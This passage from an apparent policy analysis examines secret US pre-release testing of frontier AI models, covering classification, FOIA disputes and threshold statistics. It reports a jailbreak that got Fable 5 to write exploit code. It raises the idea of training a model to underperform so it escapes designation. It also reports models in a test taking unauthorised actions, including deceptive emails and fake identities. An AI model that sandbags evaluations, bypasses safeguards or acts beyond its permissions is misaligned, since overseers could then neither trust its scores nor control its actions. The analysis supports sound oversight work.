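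By the end of August, it was still unclear whether the programme was running. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that month that "we want access to all the models." DiMolfetta reported the remark but noted that it did not establish that any developer had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, installing a copy on government computers, or borrowing it to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these are relevant to deciding which models are covered. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

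In October the president set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton's group is considering mandatory incident reporting, which would go further than anything in the June order.

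As of early December, the NSA's director appears not to have publicly designated any model as covered. However, on 6 December VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or his sources, or say whether officials had used the benchmark. If his account is accurate, developers have been treating the government's objections as binding, although the order gives officials no power to reject a model. De Mooy suspected this in August, writing that companies had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

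### What the testers receive

The government was testing unreleased models before the order existed. CAISI has agreements with five developers that allow it to evaluate models before and after public release and to do related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs from 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers. The May agreements cover more developers, but not Meta.

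Many of the models CAISI receives have reduced safeguards, which matters because a refusal and a failure look the same in a test score. If Harrow-4 completes two hacking tasks out of ten and refuses the other eight, testers learn very little about what it could do for someone who had found a way around the refusals. Testing without the safeguards removes that uncertainty.

Experts from several agencies can take part in the testing, some of which may happen in classified settings. A tester might want a classified setting to use a software flaw that the government has kept secret, or a copy of a real military network. The model then has to run on computers approved for that material, which can mean that the developer's most valuable property leaves its premises. According to Nolan, the August framework addresses this concern by keeping submitted models in high-security environments and logging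 everyone who uses them.

The government has not made public how CAISI's testing connects to the NSA's. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. The government had several that summer. Forlini writes that it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave it a cyber model ahead of release later that month. A developer could reasonably see the framework as a more formal version of its existing work with CAISI, except that the NSA's director now decides what the result means.

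### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their newest models themselves before anyone else gets them, mostly for programming and AI research. The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so it is unclear how the procedure applies to a model with no planned release. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the administration's AI policies, calls this a loophole. It estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. One prominent developer, Safe Superintelligence, has never released a model, and the institute says the government cannot see what the company has built.

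The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but the institute notes that this may not involve testing at a particular stage, or at all. The reported instruction to submit launch-ready models makes early testing less likely.

A model can do harm without being released. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Nolan writes that an unreleased model was partly responsible. A spy who stole such a model would have a better model than the defenders were using. Nolan also cites a report that the framework limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. That limit would help for at most 30 days, near the end of internal use that may have lasted months.

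The institute proposes three remedies. The agencies could interpret the existing framework to include internal models, or the president could require leading companies to hand them over. A lighter option is regular reports, perhaps monthly, of benchmark scores and the computing power each company devotes to internal use. Each remedy would apply when a model matches or beats the company's own best on the NSA's benchmark.

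Harrow can't run a classified benchmark itself, so it would have to hand over the model to find out whether it was required to. A rule based on public tests, or on the computing power used in training, would be cruder, but Harrow could apply it alone. The reporting option comes closest to this and would be the easiest to start with, though it would still depend on Harrow reporting honestly.

### A worked threshold decision

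Even when testers have the right model, it is hard to decide whether it crosses a threshold. The NSA's scores are secret, but Britain's AISI has published results that show the difficulty. In its evaluations of a simulated attack on a company network, one model completed 3 of 10 runs and another completed 6 of 10. Under a hypothetical rule covering any model that completes at least half of its runs, only the second would be covered.

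Ten runs are a small sample, however. A model's true completion rate is the share of runs it would finish if testers could repeat the exercise indefinitely, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method calculates each end of that range separately. For Model A, the lower end is about 7%, the rate at which 3 or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which 3 or fewer would be equally rare. The table also gives the interval for Model B, and the intervals for both models if 100 runs of each produced the same proportions.

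| Completed runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Model A) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (Model B) | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 (hypothetical) | 60% | 50% to 70% |

With ten runs, both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model is above or below the threshold. Coverage then depends on how the NSA treats this uncertainty. If it covers every model that might plausibly be above the threshold, both models are covered. If it covers only models that are very probably above the threshold, neither is. If it uses the observed rate alone, only Model B is covered. A classified rule could be any of these, and a developer who knew the threshold was 50% would still not know which.

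Luck can also reverse a verdict. Take a model with a true rate of 40%, which should not be covered. The chance that it completes five or more of ten runs anyway is the sum of the chances of each such result:

P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10 ≈ 0.37

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed. So the test would wrongly cover this model more than a third of the time. With 100 runs and the same rule, the chance falls to about 3%. Some cases are still close, since the lower end of the interval for 60 successes in 100 runs is 49.7%, just below the threshold.

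Cost is not a strong reason to stop at ten. At the $168 per run that Help Net Security reported for AISI's hardened network, a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000. They would take about 64 days if done one after another, longer than the government's 30 days, but testers can do many at once. A hundred runs on one network would measure precisely how the model does there, but it may do much better or worse on another, so a tester with a fixed budget would often learn more from ten runs on each of ten networks.

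The set-up matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose Model B's six successes took 6, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 19 hours. If the testers had stopped every run after 12 hours, they would have counted three successes and given Model B the same score as Model A. Better software tools or a higher spending limit could raise a score.

Whether to allow internet access is a harder choice. A real attacker has it, so a test without it may underestimate the danger. But Nolan reports that when AISI gave two models internet access in July, with some of their safeguards off, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on a software-sharing site. If an agency cuts the connection to avoid this risk, a model may score lower, and the agency should allow for that when it sets the threshold.

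The 50% line is open to question because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. By that measure Model A is nearly as worrying as Model B, and a threshold of one success in ten might make more sense than five. The lower threshold would be appropriate when an attacker loses nothing by failing, but reliability matters more when a network's defenders notice the first attempt and respond.

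### Whether the NSA should be the judge

There are good reasons for the NSA to choose the test's tasks, time limit and threshold, and to decide how to treat borderline scores. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models the way an adversary would. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, many with clearances. The agency also knows from its own intelligence which techniques foreign hackers have already mastered, so it can concentrate on techniques that would be new to them.

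A classified test can use targets that civilian testers don't have, and so provide evidence that a simulated company network can't. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that US intelligence agencies and Anthropic had tried Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that it found some vulnerabilities within hours.

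Public accounts of the same episode differ. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing the information to the NSA's director. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that finding vulnerabilities within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it is central to a cyber capability test. More than 100 security experts and executives separately wrote that the Mythos models were good at both but "not uniquely good". The public cannot tell which description fits the classified result.

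AISI is a civilian body that runs demanding cyber tests, so the skills can exist outside an intelligence agency if a government pays for them. This is one weakness in the argument from expertise, but building up CAISI would take money and time, and the NSA already has the people.

The main objection to the NSA is that it has a stake in the result. It collects foreign intelligence, and unfixed software flaws help it do that. DiMolfetta cites New York Times reporting that the agency already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the agency wants early access to as many models as possible, it may favour a low threshold, which would cover more of them. If it is using a model to find holes in foreign networks, it may prefer that trusted partners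 get the model late, because they will use it to fix the same holes.

The order limits the harm somewhat. Early access lasts no more than 30 days, and the NSA cannot lawfully use section 3 to block a release. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA, to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The NSA has a defensive mission too, and has recently acted on it. On 2 December, after developers reported AI discoveries that could weaken common encryption, it urged agencies that work with national-security systems to move to stronger methods, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. VandeHei adds that developers had told the NSA and CAISI privately about their progress and that the administration had asked them to pause the work. An agency that cared only about reading other people's messages would have had reason to keep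 quiet. The warning is encouraging after Dual EC, although outsiders cannot tell whether the agency also found a use for the discoveries.

Some critics object to the test's classified setting more than to its motive. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, told reporters that it belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* counters that people are asking too much of the test. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's practical value is in giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of a secret preview but a poor one of secret designation, because the government could preview models for its own benefit without sorting them into covered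 and uncovered ones in a way that affects their developers.

Most of the NSA's advantages are stronger reasons to have it write tasks, supply intelligence and run tests than to give its director the final decision, where the agency's own interests could do the most damage. A civilian official with a clearance could make that decision using the NSA's evidence, after hearing from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and move the testing itself to federally funded research centres. Either change would slow the process, and a civilian without technical staff might approve whatever the NSA sent, much as NIST did with Dual EC.

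De Mooy proposes leaving the NSA in place but adding a public screen, based on computing power or listed capabilities, to tell developers whether to expect a review. She points out that for decades US export rules published thresholds for things like encryption key length, so companies knew when the rules applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison isn't exact, because a company can read key length off its own design but has to measure a model's hacking ability, with all the difficulties of the ten runs above. A public screen would therefore catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But Harrow could at least work out before its launch, without a clearance, whether the NSA was likely to be interested.

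## Who can see the results and hold the tester to account

The NSA's test was secret from the start. CAISI, the government's civilian tester, used to publish some of its results but stopped in June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order. Officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. That account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

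The White House did not explain the decision. Its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI plans. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connects the halt to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Both explanations may be right. A short pause would have been easy to defend because the agencies had not yet worked out which results were sensitive, but that defence is much weaker six months later, with the framework long finished.

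Even before the halt, CAISI kept most of its work private, including its tests of unreleased models, and officials chose what outsiders could see. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it published joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 and May 2026, it published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

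Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the two men to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Neither seems to have replied publicly. The letter has no legal force, and Cairncross has since lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer at the Department of War, is replacing him.

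The assessments had still not resumed on 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let political staff alter or mute findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

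The centre, now called CAISSI, still publishes guidance on how to test models, but it cannot tell the public the results of its own tests. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). It also helped Scale AI, a data company, build a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark's 600 questions and released some of the results itself, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

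### Who at the company may read a result

Suppose the NSA gives Harrow-4 a test of 50 tasks and has secretly set the threshold at 25. Harrow-4 completes 29, and the director designates it as covered. An analyst writes a report containing the score, the tasks and a record of what the model did.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying that report. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law, inefficiency or a mistake, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

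These limits are hard to enforce because they concern motive. If the analyst discovers that one of the tasks was faulty, the NSA is not allowed to classify the report to conceal the fault, but it can classify the report because it describes the tasks, which keeps the fault secret too. Authorised holders of the report can formally challenge its classification. An outsider can ask the agency to review whether the report still needs protection, and can appeal a refusal to a panel of officials from several agencies, but this takes a long time and the outsider has to argue without having read the report.

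At Harrow, the clearance and need-to-know rules keep most of the staff from seeing the report, and anyone who reads it must first sign a nondisclosure agreement. The NSA could write an unclassified version for the engineers that describes the weakness but leaves out the tasks. Budd reads the 2026 order as letting the NSA's director decide whether to share an assessment with developers or researchers, neither of whom has a right to receive anything.

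Harrow can publish its own tests of Harrow-4 unless a law or agreement prevents it. For example, it could announce that Harrow-4 broke into eight of ten practice networks in the company's laboratory. The government didn't produce those results and doesn't control them, so it cannot classify them simply because they would be useful to an enemy. Other laws can restrict publication, including those that allow secrecy orders on patent applications and export controls on some technical data. Harrow may also have accepted limits on publication in its agreement with the government.

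Harrow cannot publish the score of 29 out of 50, even though it describes Harrow's own product, because the NSA produced it and it is classified. An engineer who has seen the NSA's tasks might also help design the company's public test. If that test resembles the secret one too closely, publishing it could reveal classified information, so Harrow would be wise to have people who haven't seen the NSA's tasks design the public test.

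Rival developers have even less access. A cleared engineer at another company has no need to know Harrow's score, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without authorisation. *New AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the confidentiality protections in the 2026 order will be critical to developers who want to limit the further spread of their models. Those protections are reasonable, but they prevent companies from finding out whether the NSA has treated them all alike.

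### Congress, auditors, courts and allies

Members of Congress do not need security clearances to see classified information, although their staff do. The National Security Act of 1947 requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. The committees could argue that this duty covers an NSA test of a model's hacking ability. The agency could answer that testing a commercial product is a security service rather than an intelligence activity. Even if the committees are right, they may have to ask for individual results, because the duty does not require the agency to send them every test report.

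The armed services committees, which oversee the Department of War, and the commerce and science committees, which oversee NIST, also have a claim to oversight. They can subpoena documents and withhold money, but the executive branch often resists and the two sides usually negotiate. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, so the president's party will no longer control the committees' subpoenas.

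A committee that sees a result generally can't tell voters about it. Senate rules let the intelligence committee seek to release classified information over the president's objection, but the full Senate may have to vote. The committee took a milder approach in 1978, when it published a summary on the Data Encryption Standard that stated conclusions but left out the evidence.

The GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue to get them. It can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and intelligence agencies may also withhold material about sources and methods. As Hickok notes, the 2026 order gives the GAO no role, but a congressional committee could already ask it to examine whether the NSA's test is sound. The GAO's progress would depend largely on the NSA's cooperation.

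The NSA's inspector general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, may be better placed, because the office's staff work inside the agency and are legally entitled to its records. They could compare every developer's results and check that the agency applied the same threshold to all of them. NSA employees who think the test is seriously flawed can also take their concern to the inspector general and, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees. But the inspector general has limited independence from the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, and their successors know that he could dismiss them too.

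Judges do not need clearances either, but they see the result only if someone brings a case that requires it. The government can then claim the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. If the court accepts the claim, it decides the case without that evidence or, sometimes, has to dismiss the case.

American officials may share classified information with a foreign government only if the national disclosure policy allows it. Britain perhaps has the best chance of seeing the results because the NSA and its British equivalent, GCHQ, have exchanged signals intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946. But the US government decides what to share, and Axios reported that US allies were still waiting in August to learn even the rules for the most powerful models. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the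 NSA to certify AI systems for their own use.

Journalists have no right to see classified test results, but they can usually publish them if they obtain them. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The person who leaks a classified result, however, can go to prison. The public therefore tends to learn about these results in fragments, like the contradictory accounts of what Mythos did to classified networks.

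### What a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies. Hickok writes that the 2026 order leaves no way to obtain the test's criteria or results under the Act. That slightly overstates the order's effect, because an executive order can't repeal the Act. However, several of the Act's nine exemptions fit this subject closely.

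Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group critical of the administration, requested the voluntary framework for reviewing models on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. The White House science office soon sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that officials are choosing, without any oversight, which companies can release products.

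In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the government then declined to hand over the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October it sent an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, lists what they are:

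| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. In August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official must direct this document by document. The government's letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. This wording doesn't exactly match the standard for any of the three classification levels, which are "damage" for Confidential,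 "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields cyber-threat information that companies share with the government. This makes some sense for the correspondence, but it is less obvious how the Act applies to a framework that the government wrote itself.

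Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, commercial information counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. The government says it identified the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which is probably its strongest argument.

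Exemption 5 protects certain internal documents, including advice given before a decision, legal advice and presidential communications. The protection for advice generally doesn't let an agency withhold a final policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, says the agencies involved have no executive privilege, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). His point is a good one for the Treasury or NIST, but less clear for the National Cyber Director's office, which is part of the Executive Office of the President. No court had ruled on any of these claims when Bot Mutiny reported them in early November.

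According to the index, the 28 emails and letters approved partners for early access to "a covered model", so officials had been using that label in practice. The first dates from five weeks before the framework, so the use of the label does not prove that the NSA's director had made a formal finding.

A judge in a FOIA case reviews the agency's decision afresh and can read the records in private, but judges usually give great weight to an agency's explanation of why release would be dangerous. Protect Democracy's best hope is that the court will order the harmless parts released. Its lawsuit does not include the NSA. Someone who asked that agency for Harrow-4's score would face Exemption 1 and a 1959 law that protects information about the NSA's activities. The agency might even refuse to confirm that it had tested the model.

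### Errors that could go unnoticed

The test itself may be badly built. Suppose six of the NSA's 50 tasks are faulty and impossible to complete. A model that completes 24 tasks falls below the threshold of 25, even though it has completed 55% of the 44 working tasks. If the threshold was meant to be half of the tasks, the NSA has classified a dangerous model as safe enough to skip early review. Neither the developer nor the public would have any reason to question the result.

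Scoring can also go wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. They miss serious mistakes the agent made on the way. A hacking test that recorded only whether the model broke in could count a lucky accident as skill. An outsider would need the record of each step to notice the error, and that record is among the most sensitive parts of the report.

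The NSA could also apply the threshold unequally. It might allow one company's model 20 hours for each task and another's 12, or excuse a borderline score for a company that the White House likes. The framework's vague "state-of-the-art" condition gives officials some room to do this. Allen says that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. That doesn't show that the NSA has treated developers unequally, but they couldn't detect it if it did, because each sees at most its own result.

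Finally, officials might ignore a sound result for political reasons, which a better test would not prevent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced it offline, and that the test had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. To recognise this failure, an overseer would need to see both the finding and the decision.

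### How much has to stay secret

There are two good reasons to hide the tasks. The first is that they show how to carry out attacks. A task might use an unpatched software flaw, and a criminal could follow the record of a successful run to exploit it.

The second is that developers can train on leaked tasks, which usually raises the score. Suppose a model would normally complete 20 of the 50 tasks, including four of the ten that leaked into its training data. Training on the leaked tasks lets it complete all ten, so its score rises to 26 and the NSA designates it by mistake. A developer that wants to avoid the label has an incentive to lower its model's score instead. If Harrow secretly trained Harrow-4 to fail five of the tasks it can do, the model's score would drop from 29 to 24 and it would escape designation with its abilities otherwise intact.

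Neither reason justifies hiding everything else. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to "hide how the program works". Classification rules already require officials to mark which paragraphs of a document are classified, so even a report on the test itself could have public parts. Biometric Update notes that the 2026 order doesn't require public criteria or an unclassified summary of outcomes, but the order doesn't forbid them either.

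**The NSA could publish its methods and keep its tasks secret.** NIST already works this way elsewhere. In July it launched a platform that grades models on data NIST supplies, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes as exclusive to the programme. DualChem also withholds its data from developers, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, Scale's head of policy told FedScoop. If the NSA published the number of tasks, the time limit, the number of runs and its rule for borderline scores, outsiders could work out how often luck would change a verdict. They still couldn't find the six faulty tasks. If the NSA also published the threshold, developers would know what score to stay under.

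**Delayed release.** A task becomes less sensitive once vendors have fixed the flaw it uses. Suppose the NSA retired ten of its 50 tasks each year, chosen at random, and published those that were safe to release. If all ten were, the chance that at least one of the six faulty tasks was among them would be:

1 − C(44, 10) / C(50, 10) ≈ 0.76

Outside experts would therefore have about a three-in-four chance of seeing a faulty task in the first year. That would be too late to help the developers already affected, but in time to improve the next test. Classified information usually stays secret for much longer. Officials must set a date or event for declassification, often ten years away, and by then a finding about a 2026 model would be mainly of historical interest. Tasks based on the government's own networks might have to stay secret for that long.

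**Unclassified summaries.** The NSA could report each year how many models it had tested, how many it had designated and how long the reviews took. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly statistics on their use of some surveillance powers. But there are so few frontier developers that these figures could identify a company. If the NSA reported one designation in a quarter when only Harrow had released a major model, readers could work out which model it was. A summary also cannot prove that the test is any good, as the Senate's account of DES showed. It would be more useful if the inspector general wrote it and stated whether the NSA had given every developer the same tasks, time limits and threshold.

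### Britain's institute publishes more

Britain's AISI shows that a body concerned with national security can publish results. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director. But AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry.

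AISI has published success rates, running times and costs for named models in its hacking tests, along with the router mistake that affected one of them. Readers can't learn how to carry out an attack from these figures. Developers also publish some of AISI's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

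AISI withholds sensitive test questions, especially in chemistry and biology, and details of methods for getting around a model's safeguards. It has sometimes withheld models' names too. In May 2024, for example, it reported results for five models identified only by colours. Developers receive more detail in private, but readers can't check whether a particular biology question was fair, much as Americans can't check the NSA's tasks.

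Openness is also easier for AISI because its tests have no automatic consequences. It has no regulatory powers, so it doesn't need to hide a threshold that developers might try to stay under. It relies on companies to give it access to their models, which could tempt it to be gentle with them. However, the vulnerabilities that the companies themselves report suggest that it still tests them rigorously. GCHQ may run its own classified tests, and the public would know no more about those than about the NSA's.

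The choice of ministry affects how outsiders can legally scrutinise the tester. A parliamentary committee can question AISI's leaders in public, and the National Audit Office can examine how its department spends money. Anyone can request AISI's records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, although the department can refuse on grounds of national security or commercial harm, and must be especially careful with anything from GCHQ. GCHQ is outside the Act, so if ministers moved the tests there, nobody could use the Act to request the results from the agency.

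## When the government restricts a model on undisclosed evidence

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could not use its new public model, Claude Fable 5, because the Commerce Department had restricted it on unpublished evidence. Commerce used export-control law, which lets it require a licence before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners, rather than Executive Order 14409 or the NSA's classified test. Statements from Anthropic and officials make the order of events fairly clear, but the evidence is much harder to judge.

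### From launch to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme. Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards, since nobody doubted what the model could do without them.

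Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method of bypassing the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned that people would probably find narrower ones.

Anthropic says researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds its own, so it had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to find fault with it. It is unclear how the researchers' findings reached the government. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns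 with the White House.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

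The government did not publish the letter, but reporters obtained it. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026) says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that the letter mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. These accounts are compatible if the letter named a danger the law covers but gave no facts connecting the models to it.

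Anthropic complied, but disputed both the evidence and the remedy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had prompted the order, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. It added that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

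That first statement mentioned only finding vulnerabilities. The second, on 30 June, also mentioned the exploit code and described Anthropic's own comparison, in which several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit.

This is the right kind of comparison, because a bypass matters much less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and their method might unlock more. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but does not say how hard it tried to push the method further. It also described Amazon's report without publishing it, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

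### Restoring access

The government restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted by Reddie (2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government's concern was who could use the models, since it had approved each organisation on the list. Commerce said it had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong people, but the letter's quoted passages do not include its method.

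Meanwhile Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens Fable 5's requests and answers. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI had been told that month to stop publishing assessments, so the public learned its view from Anthropic. Anthropic's wording also seems to cover both sets of safeguards. If CAISI thought the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why Commerce kept the model offline while Anthropic replaced them.

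Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not learn from either phrase what it would have to fix to have controls on its own model lifted.

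Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It said some of these promises described existing work and others were new proposals. It isn't clear whether Commerce had demanded any of them.

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A shared scale would have made the June dispute between Commerce and Anthropic more specific, but they would still have needed someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring.

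### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it covers only that technique, not all jailbreaks or harmful requests. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, how much they varied, or the blocking rate before the change. It said that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

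A researcher trying to reproduce the figure would need:

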